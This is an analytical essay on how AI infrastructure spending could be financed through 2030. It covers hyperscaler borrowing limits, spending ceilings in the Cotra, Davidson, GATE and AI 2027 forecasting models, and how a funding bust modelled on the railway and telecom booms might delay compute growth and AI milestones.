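JPMorgan estimated in August that hyperscalers could issue about $1.7 trillion more in high-grade bonds (ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026)). The middle case would use this up during 2030 and the high case during 2029. By then the middle case would have added about $2.1 trillion of bonds. By an extension of Morgan Stanley's calculation, that would cut the four strongest companies' interest cover to about 3 if their earnings stayed the same, which is below Oracle's and SpaceX's level today. If their earnings doubled, it would be about 6.5, which most lenders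 would accept.

Company cash is the first source to fall short in 2030 for the same reason, which is that lenders and shareholders rely on it to be repaid. In the middle case for 2027, it pays for about 45% of the spending. To pay for the same share of the $8 trillion in 2030, the five hyperscalers would need operating cash flow of about $3.8 trillion, so it would have to grow about 52% a year from 2026. Over the past year, Alphabet's cash flow fell and Amazon's grew by 29%.

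JPMorgan's estimates rely increasingly on cash. In June the bank expected $5.5 trillion of AI spending by the end of 2030, with $4.1 trillion of it borrowed, according to Eastmoney's *摩根大通* (2026). In November it expected $7 trillion between 2027 and 2031, with $2.9 trillion coming from equity, mostly the companies' own cash flow, and the same $4.1 trillion left for lenders. The periods differ, but the bank seems to think that cash has to cover most of the extra spending. Its $7 trillion for five years is less than Aschenbrenner expects in 2030 alone.

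### When the question becomes the world's saving

The shares of output in the table assume that world output was $112 trillion in 2025 and grows by 5.5% a year including inflation. Morgan Stanley expects growth of 3.3% after inflation in 2027 (Sözcü's *Morgan Stanley'den 2027 tahmini*). The shares also assume that the world invests about a quarter of its output, roughly as it has for years. World investment would then be about $31 trillion in 2027, $33 trillion in 2028 and $37 trillion in 2030.

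At 3% of world investment, AI competes with other borrowers without changing much for the whole economy. In 2030 it would take more than a fifth. Between 2028 and 2030, annual world investment would grow by nearly $4 trillion and AI spending by $6 trillion. Companies and governments would therefore have to invest over $2 trillion a year less in everything else, such as houses, factories and roads, than they did in 2028. To keep other investment at the same share of output, the world would have to save about 29% of its output instead of 25%. Saving rarely changes that much in two years, and it would probably take higher interest rates to raise it.

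AI could change this if it made economies grow much faster, as Aschenbrenner expects. But for $8 trillion in 2030 to be no larger a share of world output than $2 trillion in 2028, world output would have to quadruple in two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the labs' compute. Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, growing their compute fourfold each year would require capex to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks that pace is feasible from about $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

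AI companies already compete with governments for long-term loans. ICICI's report puts AI debt at about $500 billion in 2026, but only 23% of hyperscalers' bonds are in the longest category. At that share, AI companies would sell about $115 billion of such bonds, roughly a quarter of the $424 billion of 20- to 30-year debt that the US Treasury added in 2025. A fairer measure adjusts for how long lenders must wait for their money. On that basis, JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest estimates that debt from the five hyperscalers and Nvidia equalled 68% of the Treasury's new long-term borrowing in 2026, as of September.

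### Mistakes that distort the totals

Adding the labs' computing bills to the cloud companies' capex is an easy mistake that counts the same chips twice. It would add about $80 billion for OpenAI and $71 billion for Anthropic, raising the 2027 consensus from $1.13 trillion to $1.28 trillion. Sources of money can also be counted twice. The table leaves out Anthropic's $105 billion share sale because Anthropic spends most of the money from such sales on rent, which the cloud companies already count in their cash flow.

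A second error is to count purchase commitments as a source of money. Bank of America, using IMF data, estimates that hyperscalers have invested about $300 billion in AI companies, which have promised to buy about $1.4 trillion of computing from the same investors. The estimate also includes roughly $650 billion of debt. Adding all three to get $2.35 trillion would overstate the money available, because the $1.4 trillion consists of future payments, some of which the AI companies will make with the $300 billion.

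Morgan Stanley counts $195 billion of leases as investment in 2027 and $246 billion in 2028. A test that includes these leases in the money needed, as Morgan Stanley's $1.58 trillion does, must also count the landlords' borrowing as a source of money.

The amount companies borrow and the interest they pay can both change within months. In January 2026 Bank of America expected the five largest companies to borrow about $140 billion a year for three years (Finance News Network's *AI Boom Fuels Corporate Bond Issuance Surge*), but by early December they had raised about twice that. A Meta bond due in 2056 paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government bonds in November, compared with about 1.3 points for a similar bond in April. On $400 billion of new debt, the extra 0.9 points would cost $3.6 billion a year, which is little for companies with $700 billion of operating cash flow.

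The opposite mistake is to assume that every borrower gets the same terms as the weakest. LaC News24 says the hyperscalers will pay about 11% on their new debt, or $44 billion a year on $400 billion. But Microsoft paid at most 6.35% on its November bonds. A rate of 11% is closer to what neoclouds pay, and a test should assume that lenders both charge neoclouds more and lend them less.

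## Spending growth and ceilings in timeline and takeoff models

A timeline model estimates when AI will reach some level of ability. A takeoff model estimates how quickly AI will go from doing a small share of human work to doing nearly all of it. Both require a projection of computing power, and therefore an assumption about how much companies will spend on AI. The usual assumption is that spending starts at some level, grows at a steady rate and stops growing when it reaches a ceiling, normally a share of GDP.

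### When spending reaches the ceiling

The number of years until spending reaches the ceiling is:

years = ln(c × Y ÷ S) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + y))

S is current yearly spending, g is its growth rate, Y is GDP, y is GDP's growth rate, and c is the ceiling as a share of GDP. The numerator measures how far spending is below the ceiling, and the denominator measures how much faster spending grows than GDP.

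The four largest cloud companies plan to spend about $0.73 trillion in 2026. If that grew 77% a year, slightly faster than this year, and world output grew 5.5% a year from about $118 trillion, spending would reach 2% of world output in 2.3 years, at roughly $2.7 trillion a year. If 2% were the ceiling, spending could then grow only as fast as the economy.

| Yearly growth in spending | Years to 1% of world output | Years to 2% | Years to 4% | Years to 10% |
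|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 77% | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The exact ceiling matters less when spending grows quickly. Doubling the ceiling lets spending grow for another 1.3 years at 77% a year, but 3.3 years at 30%.

Under mid-range assumptions, companies, investors, lenders and governments could supply funding worth about 1.3% of world output in 2028 and 1.8% in 2030. A 2% ceiling is therefore slightly high for this decade. Lenders would also charge more before they stopped lending, so spending growth would probably slow as it approached a ceiling.

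### Cotra's ceiling on a single training run

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is one of the most influential timeline forecasts. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would profoundly change the economy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model, using the human brain, a human lifetime of learning, the genome and evolution as reference points. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, and her median date was 2050.

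Cotra's spending figure covers only the computing for one final training run and rises from $1 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2040. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) quotes her reasons, which come mostly from company finances. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and Cotra thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project. That would allow a project costing hundreds of billions by 2040. Salaries, data and smaller experiments might make the whole project cost two to ten times as much as the final run, so she settled on $100 billion for the run.

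She describes this growth as doubling about every two years, although going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years is closer to doubling every 2.3 years. Comparisons of her model with others use 2.5 years. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Rose Hadshar's follow-up to the comparison, suggests that the longer figure allows for growth slowing as spending nears the ceiling.

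Cotra's ceiling on spending is 1% of the GDP of the world's largest national economy, which she expects to grow 3% a year. She based the ceiling on the Manhattan Project, which she put at about 1.7% of one year's GDP spread over five years (an average of 0.3% a year), and Apollo, which she put at about 3.6% over its four peak years (0.9% a year). The Congressional Research Service puts both programmes at 0.4% in their peak year, so Cotra's Apollo figure looks more than twice as high as it should be.

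The comparison is also generous because Manhattan and Apollo were whole programmes, while Cotra's ceiling applies only to the computing for a single run. If the whole project costs two to ten times as much as the run, a run at the ceiling implies a project costing 2% to 10% of GDP. Hadshar treats the two programmes as an upper bound, because governments may never get involved and a company could spend 1% of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated.

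One per cent of US GDP was about $305 billion in 2025. If spending doubled every two years from $1 billion, it would reach that ceiling after about 18 years, in the early 2040s. If it doubled every 2.5 years, it would take until about 2048. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* makes a similar forecast. It starts with a $380 million training run in 2025, assumes growth of about 58% a year, and passes $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021, in 2040. The 90% range for that date is 2033 to 2062.

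### How far Cotra's dates move with spending

The best published test of Cotra's inputs comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The tournament included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Their median forecast was that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million. Their forecasts for later years implied that this cost would double only every 8.4 years, too slowly for spending to reach Cotra's ceiling this century.

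Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model. The probability that somebody could afford the necessary computing by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Most of the change came from slower growth in spending and slower falls in the price of computing, with spending growth the largest single cause. But the test changed spending, hardware prices and algorithms together, so it does not show the effect of spending alone.

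A rough calculation can separate the effects. In Cotra's model, computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three and a half years. Multiplying computing power by the gain from algorithms gives effective compute, the quantity used in these models to predict what AI can do. The table assumes a three-year halving time for algorithms and gives the year in which the largest training run would reach the effective compute that Cotra's own spending path reaches in 2040.

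| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | Growth | Ceiling (share of US GDP) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | doubles every 2 years | 1% | 2040 |
| $1 billion | doubles every 2.5 years | 1% | 2041 |
| $1 billion | none | 1% | 2050 |
| $35 million | doubles every 8.4 years | 1% | 2052 |
| $1 billion | 2.4-fold a year | 1% | 2038 |
| $1 billion | 2.4-fold a year | 0.4% | 2040 |

The 2.4-fold rate is how fast the cost of frontier training runs has grown each year since 2016, according to Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* Slower spending growth could delay the date by about 12 years, but faster growth could bring it forward by only about two. At the 2.4-fold rate, spending reaches the 1% ceiling around 2032, and after that the date depends only on the ceiling and on progress in chips and algorithms. Cutting the ceiling to 0.4%, the share the Congressional Research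 Service gives for the two programmes, then delays the date by less than two years.

Algorithmic progress affects the forecast more than any of these spending assumptions. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post that draws on a review by John Crox, reports that Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the date in the first row of the table would move from 2040 to 2032 with no extra spending.

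Hadshar's own inputs support the same conclusion. She lowered the cost of the largest run in 2025 to $650 million and lengthened the doubling time of spending to three years, but she also assumed faster progress in algorithms. With these inputs, the model gave a 53% chance that somebody could afford the computing for transformative AI by 2050, slightly more than Cotra's 46%. A commenter on her post objected that the most important input is the amount of computing required, and that his preferred estimate would move the median to about 2030. If the requirement is that low, companies would meet it long before spending reached any of these ceilings.

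### Davidson's model, in which AI attracts its own funding

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) starts from Cotra's method but lets AI's success change how fast spending grows. Slides on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, the economic impact attracts more investment, and the investment pays for better AI. Automation also speeds up research on chips and algorithms. A forecaster who uses Davidson's approach can't apply the ceiling formula with a single value of g, because spending grows faster as AI does more work.

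Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. In the report's abstract, on the website of the foundation Open Philanthropy, his best guess is that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects takeoff to last about three years.

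Effective compute has to grow about 21-fold a year to rise 10,000-fold in three years. Crox's review found that Cotra and Davidson had expected growth of only 3.6-fold a year before any such feedback. At that rate, effective compute would rise 47-fold in three years, so feedback would have to supply another factor of more than 200. The review puts actual growth at 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, the three-year increase would be about 1,200-fold, and feedback would have to supply only a factor of eight.

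Spending affects Davidson's result mainly through the date when spending stops growing. The next table covers the same 10,000-fold step without any feedback. It assumes that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year while training spending grows 2.4-fold a year, and that effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year once spending stops growing.

| When spending stops growing | Length of the step |
|---|---|
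| after the step is complete | 3.9 years |
| two years into the step | 5.0 years |
| at the start of the step | 6.2 years |

If spending stopped at the start, the step would therefore end a little over two years later. The real delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that improve algorithms.

Davidson's median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive work was 2043. When Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's numbers, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra and Davidson were both fairly close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computing, and attributes most of the error in their dates to their assumptions about algorithms.

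### GATE, which has no fixed ceiling

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates how much the world should invest in AI. In the model, a single planner runs the world economy to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Each year, the planner divides output among consumption, AI chips, research on better chips and algorithms, and ordinary equipment. More computing lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest the next year. The planner keeps investing until another dollar spent on AI is worth no more than a dollar consumed today.

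Some limits on spending come from the cost side. If investment grows quickly, each extra unit of computing costs more because chip factories and their suppliers cannot expand immediately. Chips also wear out, and physics limits how efficient they can become and how much heat the world's computers can give off.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner's best level of AI investment in the model for 2025 is still $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is 60 to 80 times what companies spent on AI that year, and nearly as much as total world investment in a normal year. If actual spending grew 77% a year from $0.73 trillion in 2026, it would reach 24% of world output in about 2033.

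The figure is so large because the possible gain is very large. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. If spending $25 trillion now brought such AI forward by one year, a planner who counts the full $50 trillion should spend the money. But a company that could charge for only a tenth of that value, and had a 50% chance of success, would expect to get back $2.5 trillion, so it should not spend the money.

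Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the model more realistic:

- Companies do not capture all the benefits of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors do not know how much work AI will be able to automate. In the published test, there is a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other tasks, which makes the remaining human work a tighter bottleneck.

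The first addition barely changes investment in 2025. One likely reason is that it reduces only the reward for research, while the planner still counts the full value of the chips' work. Adding the investors' uncertainty as well lowers investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion. With all three additions, the world economy in the model still grows 12% a year once AI can automate 40% of tasks.

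Potlogea and Ho say it is not entirely clear why the model's investment is so far above actual investment. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, may not know what it would cost to automate physical work, or may find such a future hard to believe. They also accept that the model may leave out something that investors can see. On balance, they think the result is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, before counting AI's possible harms.

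That conclusion seems too strong as a guide to future spending. The planner in the model can take a quarter of world output without persuading a lender, while real companies have to raise the money from investors who want to be repaid soon. The model also predicts 23% world growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's documentation says that the model's outputs are not Epoch's forecasts and that its quantities are much less reliable than its general patterns. GATE is still useful as an argument against treating 1% or 2% of GDP as a natural limit. If AI could do most human work, spending far more than that could pay off, and investors who believed this would have a reason to raise the ceiling.

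### The AI Futures Project's compute path

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) notes that Davidson's model and GATE both estimate the computing power that human-level AI needs in the same way as Cotra, then add the effect of AI automating research. The project's own team looks at the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team guessed that AI would begin to seriously improve itself once it could handle tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months.

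The project's dollar figures come from Dean's work for *AI 2027*. In it, the leading company's compute bill grows 2.5-fold a year, while worldwide AI spending grows only about 55% a year. The figures have no GDP ceiling, but one would matter little because they end in 2027.

According to the ceiling formula, the leading company's bill would reach 1% of US GDP during 2028 if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Worldwide spending would reach 2% of world output in 2029 if it grew 55% a year. If Dean's path continued to 2030, one company would pay about $1.6 trillion a year for computing, more than the five largest cloud companies together are likely to spend in 2027.

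The AI Futures Project's dates are therefore sensitive to spending mainly after 2027. If the leading company's spending stayed at its 2027 level of $100 billion instead of growing 2.5-fold a year, its computing power would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper. If the cost of each H100-equivalent kept falling by 25% a year, Dean's rate for 2027, a tenfold increase in computing power would take about eight years, compared with about two if spending also grew 2.5-fold a year.

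### What spending in 2024–2026 has already overtaken

The models' spending figures can differ a thousandfold because they cover different things, from one training run to the whole world's spending. The table compares each forecast with actual spending of the same kind.

| Forecast | What it counts | Forecast figure | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2024 | largest training run | $35 million | about $50 million for GPT-4, in 2022 |
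| Cotra, 2026 | largest training run | $1.4 billion | up to $0.3–0.5 billion for pre-training Anthropic's Mythos |
| Dean, 2026 | leading company's compute bill | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Dean, 2026 | world AI spending | $600 billion | $640 billion–$1 trillion |
| GATE, 2025 | best level of world AI investment | $25 trillion | $320–400 billion |

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2030 was about $100 million, according to comments on Hadshar's post, and their high forecast was $250 million. They made these forecasts before ChatGPT appeared, but GPT-4 had already cost more than their median that same year. The Mythos run probably cost more than the median and may have cost more than the high forecast.

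Cotra's starting point was probably too high. Epoch AI's lower starting figure of $380 million for 2025 looks closer than hers, although the Mythos estimate leaves out later stages of training and other companies may have spent more on a run. Her growth rate was too low, because the cost of the largest runs has been growing about 2.4-fold a year, compared with her 1.4-fold from 2025. Starting from $0.4 billion in 2026 and growing at the faster rate, the cost would pass her projection in 2028 and reach 1% of US GDP in about 2034, nearly a decade earlier than in hers.

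Cotra also expected that companies would not be able to raise hundreds of billions of dollars for AI until 2040. Amazon alone plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and Anthropic raised $105 billion from one sale of shares. But these companies spread the money across many models, customers and experiments, so they can afford a $100 billion training run much sooner than they will carry one out.

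Spending has not yet come close enough to any of the ceilings to test it. The largest training run in 2026 would have to cost several hundred times as much to reach 1% of US GDP. Even a three-month run on Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would cost only about $56 billion, which is less than a fifth of Cotra's ceiling but about ten times the $5.7 billion that her path allows for 2030.

The four largest cloud companies are spending more than 2% of US GDP in 2026, so a 1% limit on total capital spending would already have been exceeded. This does not refute Cotra, whose limit applies to a much smaller amount of spending, but it shows that Manhattan and Apollo are a poor guide to what private investors will collectively pay for. The more useful test of a ceiling on world spending will come around 2028, when growth at the present pace would require about 2% of world output, more than the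 middle estimate of what companies, lenders and governments could supply.

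## How a fall in financing would move the dates

If companies halved their spending on AI chips, the world's computing power would still grow, because the new chips would add to those already running. The delay to a scenario depends on how far the total stock of chips falls below what the scenario assumes, and the stock changes more slowly than spending.

### Turning missing money into months

The conversion has five steps:

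1. Choose a spending path, year by year.
2. Divide each year's spending by the cost of one H100-equivalent, including its share of the building, to get the number of new chips.
3. Add the new chips to the existing stock and subtract any that companies retire.
4. Calculate the growth rate as ln(new stock ÷ old stock) and compare it with the scenario's.
5. Find the date when the slower path reaches the stock that the scenario expected. The difference between the two dates is the delay.

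For *AI 2027*, Dean expects a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and another 60 million during 2027, which would multiply the stock by 2.5. If companies spent half as much in 2027, they would add 30 million and multiply the stock by 1.75. Since ln 1.75 ÷ ln 2.5 is 0.61, the stock's exponential growth rate would be about 61% of the rate Dean expects.

The table shows how late the world would reach 100 million H100-equivalents after cuts of different sizes. In the fourth column, the stock keeps growing at the lower rate, so purchases rise again from 2028. In the last column, purchases stay at the reduced level.

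| Cut in 2027 purchases | Stock at the end of 2027 | Growth rate compared with the scenario | Delay if the stock keeps growing at that rate | Delay if purchases stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85 million | 82% | 3 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 70 million | 61% | 8 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 55 million | 35% | 23 months | 36 months |

A one-year cut would cause a shorter delay than a lasting one. If purchases halved in 2027 and returned to 60 million chips in 2028, the delay would be six months. Cheaper chips would also shorten the delay from a lasting cut. If companies kept spending the reduced amount but chips became 25% cheaper, Dean's rate for 2027, they could buy 40 million in 2028 and the delay would be nine months.

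Dean's starting stock of 18 million H100-equivalents is reasonable but may be low. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and expects the world's compute to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which would bring the stock to between 40 million and 60 million.

The same steps give a delay for Aschenbrenner's scenario, where the money available on middling assumptions falls short of the planned spending by $260 billion in 2028 and $5.4 trillion in 2030. The next table starts from 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Dean's totals for 2027 imply a cost of $16,700 per H100-equivalent, which the table lowers by 25% a year. The available money grows 22% a year between 2028 and 2030, and the table assumes the same growth after that.

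| End of | Stock with Aschenbrenner's spending | Stock with the money available | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 260 million | 240 million | 1 month |
| 2029 | 690 million | 465 million | 7 months |
| 2030 | 1.8 billion | 830 million | 17 months |

Even if two-thirds of the scenario's spending in 2030 went unfunded, the dates would slip by less than a year and a half, because chips would be so much cheaper by then that a modest budget would still buy a lot of them.

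Chip factories may be a tighter limit than money in 2028. Dean expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow annual growth in the number of chips from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold after 2027. With chips also becoming 1.35 times as efficient, factories would make about 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. At Dean's prices, the $1.74 trillion available that year would buy 139 million. If buildings took 35% of spending, as they recently did at Alphabet, it would buy about 100 million, roughly as many as factories could make.

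### Why a slower build-out might mean slower AI

The fifth step assumes that each AI milestone needs a certain amount of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes with a stated success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months, while the compute that OpenAI used for research and development also grew at a steady rate.

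Their first equation links the time horizon to training:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A measures how good the algorithms are, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed of improvement, and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more. A larger β means good ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

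The first equation implies that the time horizon's growth rate equals s × (growth of C + growth of A), where s is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. The second implies that A settles at a growth rate of λ/β times the growth of E, because labs need ever more experiments to offset the increasing difficulty. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months. If labs also split their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E grow at the same rate as the total, which gives:

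growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, s must have been constant too. The horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of compute's, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45 and take a λ/β of about 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. The multiple is therefore about 0.89, so ten times as much research compute brings a time horizon nearly eight times as long.

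### The test on Llama and Qwen

If s is constant, models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes.

A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation within the groups, over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattened at the top of this range, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text and so used the extra compute inefficiently. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

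This is fairly weak support. The test covers only two model families, and most time horizons are estimated from other benchmark scores. The researchers measured Llama's time horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. A good fit also doesn't show that the same slope will hold for models with far more compute.

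### How long the delays are

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, which grow at the historical pace until about 2028 and then slow down. In their forecast, an AI system with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

A simple formula explains why later milestones slip further:

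delay = T × (1/f − 1)

T is the years between the start of the slowdown and the original date, and f is the new growth rate as a share of the old one. If f is 0.61, a milestone due one year after the slowdown begins arrives eight months late, and one due after five years arrives more than three years late. If a milestone due a year or two after the slowdown begins is delayed by four years, growth has fallen to between a fifth and a third of its old rate. The slowdown in OpenAI's projections is therefore sharper than the one that halving the 2027 purchases in *AI 2027* would cause.

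The delays would be longer if extra compute brought diminishing returns. In a version of the model that allows for this, a one-week time horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that forecasts time horizons for any spending path, so readers can test a scenario's budget.

### Where the model could be wrong

The model assumes that experiments depend only on compute, so extra researchers, human or artificial, cannot speed them up. This rules out self-sustaining software progress, in which AI systems improve the next generation of AI without needing more chips. When an appendix adds human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

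The same appendix equation implies that if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the effective research workforce would have to grow by a further factor of about four each year to make up the loss. The number of human researchers could not grow that fast, but the number of AI researchers conceivably could, although they also run on chips.

There are signs that AI has begun to speed up AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, a shortage of chips would still slow Anthropic, but by less than the proportional rule predicts.

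Time horizons have also grown faster than the paper assumed. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. The Whitfill model predicts a doubling time of about 6.8 months with a multiple of 0.89 and compute growing fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, so compute growth alone does not seem to explain the recent pace. At a four-month doubling time, the one-month horizon that the old trend put in 2029 would arrive around the beginning of 2028, before OpenAI's budget was due to slow.

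Those budget projections date from September 2025 and come from a press report whose headline gave the computing cost as $350 billion. OpenAI's commitments through 2030 are now around $750 billion. The two figures may not cover exactly the same period, but the paper's slowdown probably starts too early, unless OpenAI fails to raise the money.

### Why a bust might cost less time

Finished data centres would keep running even if their owners went bankrupt. Electricity is only a small part of a site's yearly cost, and most of the rest pays back the original investment, so a creditor who took over the site would earn more by renting out the chips cheaply than by switching them off.

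Chips would also get cheaper. If Nvidia cut its margin enough to make clusters 25% cheaper, companies in the halved-spending case could buy 40 million H100-equivalents in 2027 instead of 30 million. The stock of chips would double, and if purchases stayed at that level, the delay would shrink from a year to six months.

Leading labs could also take a larger share of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. With a stock of 70 million instead of 100 million, a lab would need a 29% share to have as much compute as 20% of the larger stock. OpenAI and Anthropic each had about $130 billion at the end of September, so they could outbid many other users. But Dean already assumes that the leading company's share grows about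 1.5-fold a year, so the scenario already includes some of this increase.

Much of the next year's capacity is already under construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026) uses satellite images and counts 58 gigawatts of data centres under construction in the United States, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts in operation. Dean's forecast requires 33 gigawatts of additional AI capacity worldwide in 2027. Not all of the American sites are for AI, and many will open after 2027, but with this much already being built, a loss of funding now would probably mostly affect 2028 and later.

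A slowdown could even help the largest companies' shareholders, though the companies would still build less. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* argues that scarce capital and local opposition would act as "arms control", letting Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet spend less without falling behind their rivals.

### Why a bust might cost more time

If a supplier fails halfway through construction, a lab has to wait for a new owner, new loans and sometimes new permits before the site can provide computing power. One supplier, Nscale, is building a campus in West Virginia for Anthropic under a $45 billion contract. In October the Korean news site iNews24, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic might be able to cancel the contract if Nscale could not raise the money or missed its deadline. According to Cleanview, construction of a 720-megawatt building on the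 campus started the same month.

Lenders are also becoming wary of financing chips. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) reports that loans for buying chips have been affected most, because investors fear that the loans will outlast the technology. The head of the investment firm Ares Management said he did not know how to judge how quickly chips lose value, and that his firm would stay out of such loans. Another firm, KKR, avoids remote data centres because they would be hard to repurpose. If those preferences last, the sites that fail in a bust will be the hardest to sell.

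Local opposition would make replacement sites harder to find. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* reports that Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for next year, and 50% of that planned for the year after, to open on time. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that about $64 billion of planned investment stopped in the third quarter. That is still small compared with the roughly $1 trillion that Cleanview estimates it will cost to build and equip the data centres American developers started building this year.

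A lab that is short of money would probably protect the computing power that serves paying customers. If customers use 40% of its compute, which is Patel's figure, a lab that lost a fifth of its compute and kept serving all of them would have a third less for research. The proportional rule applies to research compute, so progress would slow by more than the fall in total compute implies.

The wider economy could slow the recovery. Krugman writes in *After the Bubble Bursts* that if an AI bubble burst, it would almost certainly cause a recession, probably a worse one than after the 1990s technology boom, and that unemployment would stay high for years. Chipmakers and memory makers would also cancel new factories during a slump, and since a factory takes years to build, chips could be scarce again when demand returned.

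### How deep and how long: railways and telecoms

Two earlier investment booms give a rough idea of how far spending could fall. British railway share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847, when it reached about £44 million, or roughly 7% of national output. By the early 1850s it had fallen by around three-quarters. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had authorised during the boom. Most of the track they did finish opened after share prices crashed, with the largest addition in 1848.

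American telecom companies cut their capital spending from nearly $120 billion in 2000 to under $60 billion in 2003. Two decades later they were still spending less than in 2000, even before adjusting for inflation. Internet traffic kept growing throughout, because the companies had laid far more fibre than they needed.

The next table applies these falls to AI. In the comparison path, companies follow *AI 2027* until the end of 2027 and then buy as many chips as Dean thinks factories can make. That path costs about $1.3 trillion in 2028 and $2 trillion in 2030, less than the middle estimate of the money available. In the two busts, spending peaks at $1 trillion in 2027, falls for three years and then stays flat. Spending falls slightly faster in the railway case than it did in the real railway bust. Chips become 25% cheaper every year on all the paths.

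| Spending from 2027 to 2030 | Delay in reaching the stock expected at the end of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves, as in telecoms | about 6 months | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |
| Falls by three-quarters, as in railways | 15 months | 3.4 years | 4.8 years |

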